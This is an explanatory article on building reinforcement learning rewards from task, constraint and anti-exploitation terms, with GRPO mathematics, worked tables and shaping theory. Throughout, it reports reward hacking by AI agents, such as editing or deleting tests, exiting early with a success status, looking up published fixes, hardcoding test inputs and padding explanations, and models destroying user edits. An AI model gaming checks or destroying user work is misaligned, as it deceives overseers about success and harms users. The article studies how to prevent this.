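# Combining task, constraint and anti-exploitation terms in reinforcement learning rewards

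## What are the parts of a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Engineers have long used this method for robots and games, and they now also use it to improve large language models at conversation, mathematics and software repair.

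A reward function usually starts as a statement of the desired result, such as a robot reaching a door or tests passing. Designers usually also add limits on how the agent may achieve that result, and penalties that remove the benefit of known ways of cheating. These terms are all added together into one reward, but they serve different purposes.

### How reward becomes behaviour

The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in the current situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is the whole response. A coding agent's rollout also contains the commands it ran and their output.

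Rewards can arrive at any step of a rollout, and their sum is the return. Often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come late:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the rollout, $T$ its number of steps and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the single aim of making the average return $J(\theta)$ as large as possible, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. The direction in which to change those numbers is then

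$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. In words: run the policy many times, and push up the log-probability of every action in a rollout in proportion to that rollout's return. Nothing in the formula depends on why the return was high.

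The raw return is a poor guide to how hard to push, because a return of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and dismal on an easy one. Practical methods therefore compare each return with a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard for language models, trains a second network, comparable in size to the policy, to predict what the return should have been. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

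$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. This is the group-relative advantage. Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. The full objective also removes the incentive to move too far in one update, and it normally includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model.

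GRPO applies the same advantage $A_i$ to every token of the response, so a harmful step inside a successful rollout gets as much credit as the step that fixed the bug. This undeserved credit averages out over many rollouts only if the harmful step does nothing to raise the score.

Only reward differences within the group affect learning, too. When every response gets the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. Dividing by $\sigma$ can also make a trivial difference count as much as a large one, because $\sigma$ is small when the rewards in a group barely differ. Shen and colleagues list this among the method's distortions. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division but has noisier updates.

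### The general form

Most of the rewards in question fit one pattern:

$$R(\tau) = T(\tau) - \sum_i w_i\, C_i(\tau) - \sum_j v_j\, E_j(\tau)$$

$T$ is the task term, which rewards the result. Each $C_i$ in a constraint term measures how far the rollout broke a limit on how the agent gets the result, such as the number of protected files it deleted. Each $E_j$ is the signal in an anti-exploitation term, typically 1 when a detector flags the rollout as exploiting the reward and 0 otherwise. A detector can be a simple program, another model acting as judge, or a probe that reads the network's internal activity. The weights $w_i$ and $v_j$ are fixed numbers that set how much a violation counts relative to a unit of task reward.

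Subtracting penalties is the simplest way to combine the terms, but some designs let a violation cancel the positive reward (a veto) or apply a term only in certain cases (a gate). The choice between a bonus and a penalty is partly a matter of preference. Giving a bonus of $w$ to every rollout that respects a limit is the same as adding $w$ to all rollouts and subtracting $w$ from those that break the limit, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant $w$.

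The task term can come from a model that predicts human preferences, an AI judge, or a program that checks an answer, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. All three produce a proxy reward, which is the reward that training computes, as opposed to what the designer wants.

Software repair clearly shows the gap between a reward and the intended task, because its checks look objective. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build these tasks. They take an issue from a public code repository along with the change that fixed it, restore the code to its state before the fix, and collect tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent receives the issue description and the old code. Its reward comes from running the tests, which it normally cannot see, on its final code. A reward based only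 on the final result is called an outcome reward. Passing the tests approximates a correct fix, but an agent can also pass by deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success status.

Each of these is reward hacking: raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the designer's aim. The term does not require intent, or even a policy that represents the difference between the tests and the task. Training reinforces a hack exactly as it reinforces a real solution with the same score. (There is a formal theory of when a proxy allows this, but sorting the terms of a reward does not need it.)

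### A test that separates the roles

One test of a term is whether the designer would still want it if the task measure were perfect, meaning that it rewarded the agent if and only if the bug was really gone.

A reward function needs a constraint term even if its task term measures success perfectly, because an agent can fix a bug completely and still destroy the user's work in the process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered user edits during a rollout. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

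An anti-exploitation term would be unnecessary if the task reward could distinguish intended solutions from exploits, such as a repair that a coding agent looked up instead of working out. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, describes one such term. During training, a monitor checked each rollout's commands, network accesses and file edits for patterns such as a search for the original published fix, and a match triggered a penalty. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real repository issues, the share of rollouts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor was 28.57% without this training and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor set the penalty and counted the exploits, so any exploit it missed was counted as a clean pass.

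That last example shows a weakness in the test, because the answer depends on how broadly the designer defines the task. If the task includes everything the designer cares about, a perfect measure would already cover the user's files, and constraint terms would be unnecessary too. If the task is only to produce a working patch, looking up the answer is a good way to do it, and a ban on lookups becomes a constraint. I don't think there is a neutral way to choose between these definitions. In practice, it works to write down the result that the task term is supposed to verify before classifying the other terms. For Qwen's training, that result has to be something like "the model can repair this code by itself", because a model that learns to look up old fixes has learned little that helps with a new bug.

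Length penalties on chatbots are a different kind of borderline case because the same code can serve either purpose. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference. The policy then pads its answers with repetition and empty phrases, which Wang and colleagues call the most common form of reward hacking. A per-word penalty that offsets the excess reward for length is an anti-exploitation term, because the designer would remove it if the reward model could recognise padding.

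But long answers also cost money to generate and take time to read. Shen and colleagues describe several methods that reward short reasoning to improve efficiency. One of them, LASER, gives a bonus to correct responses that stay within a target length. Efficiency would still be a reason to limit length even if correctness were judged perfectly, so here the length term is a constraint.

The right weight for a length penalty depends on its purpose. If the penalty is a constraint, its weight should reflect the burden each word places on the operator or the reader. If it is an anti-exploitation term, its weight should match how much the reward model over-rewards each word, and should shrink whenever somebody improves the reward model. A designer who has forgotten which purpose a penalty served can't tell when to remove it.

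### A worked example

In this invented example, a coding agent earns a reward of 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Trying to fix the code works 30% of the time, while editing the tests always makes them pass. The user has told the agent to keep certain large files, but deleting them would speed up both approaches because every build and search would run faster.

The example discounts later rewards so that finishing faster earns more (language-model training mostly sets $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting). A pass at the normal pace is worth 0.9, and a pass at the faster pace is worth 1. An honest attempt that keeps the files then earns 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 on average.

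We now add a constraint term that subtracts 0.5 for deleting the files and an anti-exploitation term that subtracts 1 for editing the tests. For the moment, we assume that the detector makes no mistakes and that neither penalty is discounted.

| Behaviour | Outcome reward alone | Constraint term added | Anti-exploitation term added | Both added | Perfect task measure, nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
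| Honest, keeps files | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Honest, deletes files | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Edits tests, keeps files | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Edits tests, deletes files | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward alone, the behaviour the designer wants gets the lowest reward of the four. Adding only the constraint term produces an agent that preserves the user's files but edits the tests, while adding only the anti-exploitation term produces one that leaves the tests alone but deletes the files. The wanted behaviour gets the highest reward only when both terms are included. The last column applies the sorting test. With a perfect measure, editing the tests gets no reward even without a penalty, but deleting the files still gets 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the wanted behaviour.

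The result in this example depends on how often the detector catches test edits. Honest work gets a higher average reward than editing the tests while keeping the files only if the average penalty for editing exceeds 0.63. A detector that catches half of the edits lowers the average reward for editing by only 0.5, to 0.40, which is still higher than the reward for honest work.

With group-relative advantages, a penalty can discourage a hack only if some rollouts in the group do something else. Suppose a group has four rollouts, all of which keep the files: two honest failures, one honest success and one edit of the tests. Under the outcome reward they score 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.45, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the hack is reinforced as strongly as the real repair. With the anti-exploitation term, the last score becomes −0.1 and the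 advantages become roughly −0.49, −0.49, +1.72 and −0.74. But if all four rollouts edit the tests and the detector flags them all, every score is −0.1 and the update from that group is zero.

Normalization also magnifies small differences. Suppose four honest attempts all succeed, but two of them delete the files. Without a constraint term, the two that keep the files score 0.9 and the two that delete them score 1. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of 0.05 again gives advantages of −1 and +1. A time saving worth 0.1 therefore pushes the policy towards deletion as hard as the difference between failure and success pushed it in the first group. The constraint term reverses the signs, and any weight above 0.1 would give the same advantages as the weight of 0.5.

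The assumption that editing the tests always works does not hold in real training, because developers now block the obvious ways to do it. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed rollouts from environments already hardened in this way. Agents tampered with the tests in 3.69% of the rollouts, and those rollouts passed 47.29% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all rollouts. Part of that gap may come from agents tampering mostly on tasks they were already failing. Rollouts that retrieved an existing solution were about as rare, at 4.32%, but passed 72.34% of the time.

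## Why is it not enough to reward the desired outcome?

An outcome reward can fail in at least three ways. The outcome may happen so rarely that the agent has nothing to learn from, the agent may reach it by conduct the designer would object to, or the measurement may register an outcome that never happened. Blocking the obvious ways to edit tests makes the measurement more accurate, but these faults need different fixes, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

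### Rare outcomes, bad conduct and false success

The goal of the dungeon game NetHack, called Ascension, is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when this happens, but agents succeed so rarely that rewarding Ascension alone gives no usable learning signal, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of documented surprises from machine learning. If rollouts were grouped in eights and an agent succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a success, and the agent would learn nothing from the others. Developers therefore usually train on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of heading for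 the amulet.

Rewarding only the right outcome may not improve how a model reaches it. V, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One version of the reward depended only on whether the model named the right decision, not on its reasons. Nearly every response named the right decision from the start, so in 137 of 150 training steps the responses all scored the same and the model learned nothing. The quality of its reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Training on an exact score for the reasons raised it to 0.871 on average. Cheating did not cause the failure, because a perfect measure of the decision would have given exactly the same rewards.

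The robot case comes from an early experiment in learning from human feedback. People watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The camera showed the scene from only one side. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, which improved the measurement, so they did not need a penalty for the trick.

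The best-known example is an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its designers used the in-game score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

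More computing power can help when the desired outcome is rare, because more rollouts produce more successes. It doesn't correct behavior that the reward ignores, and it can make false success worse by giving the agent more chances to find a way to earn the reward without doing the task.

### When can a partial reward point the wrong way?

Some incomplete rewards look harmless. If a user wants three rooms clean, a reward for cleaning two of them seems to leave something out without pushing the robot in a bad direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is really so. They call a proxy hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

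$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average return of a policy. In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers what the designer wants.

Their example is a cleaning robot, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the robot can only follow fixed plans, such as "clean the attic and the kitchen", a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because no plan scores higher than another on the proxy but has a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though its true value is lower.

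The result changes if the robot can choose at random what to clean. Under a proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in a hundred, averages 0.01 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher despite its lower true value. The table extends the example to other reward values and gives the largest loss of true value that can accompany a gain in proxy reward.

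| Payment for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Fixed plans only | Random choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | just under 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | just under 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0 | just under 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | 0 | just under 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0 | just under 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a term for the kitchen can reduce the possible loss, but only the exact weight eliminates it, and a weight of 2 is as bad as leaving the term out.

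The general result has the same form. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same, or if the two rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but its Theorem 1 also allows identical rankings.) The reason is that a policy's average return is a weighted sum:

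$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, the average discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the reward function gives the weights. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction where return rises fastest.

Let $u$ be the arrow of the true reward and $v$ the arrow of the proxy, both scaled to length 1, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. A small step $\varepsilon(v - u)$ from the current policy, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, changes the proxy return by $\varepsilon(1 - \cos\alpha)$ and the true return by $-\varepsilon(1 - \cos\alpha)$. Unless the arrows coincide, this step raises one and lowers the other. Linearity matters because it keeps each arrow the same everywhere, so no region of policies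 exists in which the two rewards agree. (Strictly, the arrows are the parts of the two rewards that lie within the space of achievable visit counts.)

The argument requires that a policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set being considered. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition because training can slightly raise or lower any action's probability. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since both sets still allow such changes.

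The result reverses for a finite set of policies, because these are isolated points. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the true reward is treated as a vector and rotated gradually, two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. A proxy that changes the ranking only by creating ties is unhackable because it doesn't reverse the order of any two policies.

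Language models do not fit neatly into either case. They have infinitely many possible policies because their token probabilities can vary continuously. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't adjust every probability separately, and the theorem does not strictly apply. The paper only partly resolves what happens for such in-between sets of policies.

Calling a reward hackable is also a weak criticism, because the definition counts any reversed pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The paper gives the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which will probably not solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its reward ranks that outcome badly. The result is still a good guide to what added terms can do. Each well-weighted term brings the proxy's direction closer to that of the true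 reward and reduces the loss a reversal can cause, but closing the gap completely would take every quantity the designer cares about, each at its exact weight.

### Can one number express every goal?

All of this assumes that there is a true reward to approximate. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward Is Enough*, arguing that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence.

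Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that an agent that has to balance several objectives should represent them separately, and that building powerful agents around a single number would be unsafe even if it worked. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a reward can produce intelligence without producing the particular behaviour a designer wants.

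*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, an agent might turn left or right in each of two rooms, alternating between them whichever way it turns. The designer accepts either direction as long as the agent uses the same one in both rooms. With rewards $L_1, R_1$ in one room and $L_2, R_2$ in the other (and no discounting), the two acceptable policies earn $L_1 + L_2$ and $R_1 + R_2$, while the two unacceptable ones earn $L_1 + R_2$ and $R_1 + L_2$. The acceptable policies' earnings add up to the same total as the unacceptable policies' earnings, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

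This obstacle disappears if the agent's observation includes its previous turn, because the designer can then reward repeating it. The obstacle also doesn't prevent a designer from making one chosen behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a reward can make any desired behaviour optimal if it can depend on the whole history, and they adapt the construction to rewards without memory. Making a single policy optimal is a much weaker requirement than ranking all policies correctly, but rankings matter in practice because training rarely reaches the best policy.

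In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that most ways of trading off several objectives cannot be expressed as a single reward, including some limits that no fixed weight can express. The same is true of most attitudes to risk, and of most tasks that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to the start.

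In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified the exact conditions under which a reward can match a designer's preferences. Four of them are the standard axioms of expected utility. The preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third one, and change without sudden jumps as probabilities change. The fifth condition is that putting the same experience in front of two possible futures must scale the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. Preferences that meet all five have a matching reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The reward hypothesis is therefore true of only some goals. Many human aims probably don't meet all five conditions.

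Designers of training systems usually find it harder to compute a reward than to define it. For example, "the hand is holding the object" is easy to reward if the program can read the forces on the fingers, but impossible to compute from a single camera. A program also cannot directly compute "the bug is gone", so developers approximate it with a finite set of tests. Most anti-exploitation terms compensate for rewards that designers could define but not compute.

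### What faulty checkers do to training

Measuring the harm a faulty reward does requires the correct reward, which is normally unavailable. V and colleagues built a task where a program can compute the correct reward. In this task, an access-control program checks ten features of a request, such as the tool it uses and the requester's role, and allows or blocks it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to settle a decision. The true reward compares the features the model cites with those sets, giving credit for features that matter and subtracting credit for irrelevant ones.

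The experiment then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven faulty checkers, while the exact reward scored every rollout in the background. The model started at 0.731. With the exact reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

| Fault in the checker | What training produced | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pays when the cited features settle the decision, with no charge for extra ones | Padding with irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
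| Pays for the share of needed features cited, with no charge for extra ones | Padding with irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Pays only for naming the decision | Almost no learning signal | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% / 15% / 30% of the time | Weaker learning as errors increase | 0.821 / 0.678, 0.648 / 0.641 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | Little or no harm | 0.844, 0.806 |
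| Works from a rule list with one rule missing | Little or no harm | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | Little or no harm | 0.865 |

The model exploited two of the seven faults, both by citing too much. One late explanation listed eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first run of that kind, the faulty checker scored held-out explanations at 0.940, while their true reward had fallen to 0.667. Heavy random noise lowered true reward by about as much, but the noisy checker's own scores were also low, so a designer would have seen that something was wrong.

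Both exploited checkers overestimated the quality of behaviour that the model could easily produce. The missing rule made scores too low but rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, and group-relative training depends mostly on that order. The paper recommends a penalty for irrelevant features, which this report calls an anti-exploitation term.

The padding checker consistently lowered true reward compared with exact training, but the size of the loss is less certain. It was 0.218 in the original setup. Ten further runs, on different software and with two different models, all showed smaller losses, between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

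Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, asked when rising reward hides falling correctness. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses that it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $p(1-q)$. It falls when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share doubles from 20% to 40%, correct responses drop from 40% to 36% and the average reward still goes up.

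Their analysis also shows that wrong responses tend to reinforce themselves, because the larger their share of accepted responses, the more they contribute to the next update. In simulated one-step tasks, correctness improved during training when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. It improved and then declined when 30% were wrong, and declined throughout when 50% were wrong.

A designer can't tell from the training record alone whether the checker has accepted wrong responses. The checker can return the same labels when every accepted response is correct and when some are wrong, and training then runs identically and leaves the same record in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to that record can tell the two cases apart, and that no correction limited to it can guarantee fewer wrong responses without losing correct ones. The proof allows for any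 possible definition of correctness. A detector that uses a judge model can catch wrong responses the checker accepts because the judge adds information about the task from outside the record.

They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, correctness reached 95.2%. The setup made copying the hint very easy and the audits were always right, so these figures show that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect would be in ordinary training.

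Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies a checker's errors or only preserves errors that the model already made. There is a theoretical case for preservation. If training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two accepted responses have the same reward $r$, so they get the same multiplier and keep their relative odds from the reference model.

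Real training takes small steps on a network that shares its parameters across prompts, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows how this changes the result. Rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on others too, while training on prompts whose checker rejects that answer makes it less likely. In a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication, wrong answers held 12.8% of the rewarded probability before training. Their share fell to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 prompts. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share rose to 16.0% on average but varied widely between runs, and tripling the learning rate strongly amplified it.

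Two corrections to the checker removed the same number of errors, but the resulting true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. If the pattern holds for coding agents, which nobody has shown at that scale, it makes sense to address a trick that passes every task, such as exiting early with a success status, before a missing test in a single task.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

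Early evidence suggested that more capable agents would make this problem worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They then scored the agents on the reward they regarded as correct. In five of the nine cases, this score dropped as agents became more capable, and in four of those it dropped suddenly.

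In one traffic task, the true reward penalised long commutes, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged a controlled car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, whereas larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it lengthened the average commute because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

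Proxies with the wrong weights caused a drop less often than proxies that measured the wrong thing. Four proxies contained the right quantities in the wrong proportions, and one of them caused a drop. Four others replaced or omitted a quantity, such as the political cost of epidemic rules or the price of a diabetes treatment, and three of them caused a drop. The ninth measured speed on only part of the road and also caused a drop. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest looking for missing terms before tuning the weights.

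*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined the same features. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none closed the gap between their visible and hidden scores. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, with a lot of scatter. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. The gap also includes unintentional failures to make features work together, so it overstates deliberate exploitation.

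*EvilGenie* (2025) found no single trend across developers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking decreased as capability rose. On ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things. Pan and colleagues trained every agent on the flawed reward and varied how well the agent could optimise it. The newer studies compare finished models whose developers trained them in different ways, perhaps with measures against hacking. *SpecBench* came closest to the older experiment when it let agents keep revising their code against the visible tests. Extra revisions did not reliably shrink the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse. So a stronger model does not necessarily exploit more, but more optimisation against a fixed, flawed measure can still increase exploitation.

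### When the outcome alone is enough

Board games avoid all of these faults. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly and forbid every move that would count as bad conduct. An agent that plays against itself also faces an equally strong opponent, so wins are never rare. Dharna and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play, discovered the standard human corner patterns and later dropped some of them for patterns of its own. Its predecessor AlphaGo won a famous game with a move that broke the conventions taught to beginners. Adding terms about conduct has a real drawback, because a penalty for unconventional play would have discouraged these discoveries.

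When language models that answer questions with a search engine were trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers, training often collapsed. Some researchers responded by adding rewards for intermediate steps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, traced the collapse to the training method. Wrong responses often began with the same good search as correct ones, so penalizing them also made the correct responses less likely, even while the average reward was rising. The researchers stopped this with a correction that applies only when a response's likelihood falls.

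With that correction and no reward for intermediate steps, average results on seven question-answering benchmarks improved over ordinary GRPO by 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A designer who sees training stall should therefore check the optimiser before concluding that the outcome is too rare to learn from. The benchmarks scored only the final answers, so the results don't show whether the agents searched in a way users would accept.

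## How can guidance and penalties be added without creating new shortcuts?

When successes are too rare to learn from, a designer can also reward the agent for intermediate steps toward one. Engineers call this shaping, and they use it to speed up learning. The new risk is that the agent can earn reward without ever finishing the task.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent whenever it moved closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward again on every lap.

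The agent could undo its progress without penalty and then earn the same reward again. A more accurate measurement of distance would not have helped, because moving closer is a reasonable sign of progress.

### Making progress rewards cancel around a loop

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that closes this loophole. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for situations that look closer to success. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

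$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle of the rollout is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a rollout ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did in between. A rollout that never ends gives the same total, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero. The agent can't choose its starting situation $s_0$, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

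In an invented version of the bicycle task, the goal is 30 m away, reaching it gives a reward of 10, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A direct ride takes three steps of 10 m each. The agent could instead ride forever around a small circle whose far side is 30 m from the goal and whose near side is 20 m from it, with each half of the circle taking one step. The naive bonus adds 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. The potential is minus the distance to the goal in units of 10 m, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal.

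| Behaviour | Goal reward alone | With naive bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 9.80 | 12.77 | 12.80 |
| Circles forever | 0 | 50.25 | 3.00 |

The naive bonus makes circling worth almost four times as much as arriving. With potential-based shaping, the step to the near side earns 1.02 and the step back loses 0.97. Discounting leaves a small surplus on each lap, which adds up to exactly 3 over an endless ride. The direct ride also earns 3 from shaping, so it keeps its lead of 9.80.

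A naive bonus can be harmless. In this example, the direct ride would still beat circling if the bonus for each approach were below about 0.21. But the designer can calculate that threshold only by knowing the size of the goal reward, the discount factor and the loops available to the agent. Ng and colleagues proved that without such knowledge, only their form is safe. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended this result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

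### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version learned only marginally faster. But it was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms, which made it easier to tune. This is because a potential multiplied by any number is still a potential, so a badly chosen scale cannot make circling rewarding.

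Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that each action will bring. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as starting those estimates from the potential and adding no shaping. A potential is therefore a first guess at how valuable each situation is, and the agent has to unlearn it if it is bad.

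This kind of shaping also can't fix a wrong task term, because it preserves the ranking of policies even when that ranking is bad. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy if the designer had added a potential that rose along the race course. Shaping can't enforce limits on conduct either. If deleting the user's files raises the return, adding a potential doesn't stop deletion from being the agent's best choice.

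In GRPO, a potential that returns to zero at the end of each rollout leaves the advantages unchanged. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the potential adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total. Suppose four attempted repairs all fail, and their final code passes 0%, 20%, 20% and 60% of the tests. If the potential is the share of tests passed and drops to zero when the rollout ends, the four totals are equal and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the designer keeps the final potential, the totals differ and the agent can learn from them, but it now earns reward for partial repairs and the theorem no longer applies.

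No such theorem covers penalties, because a useful penalty has to change which behaviour scores best. Designers have to check each penalty for side effects.

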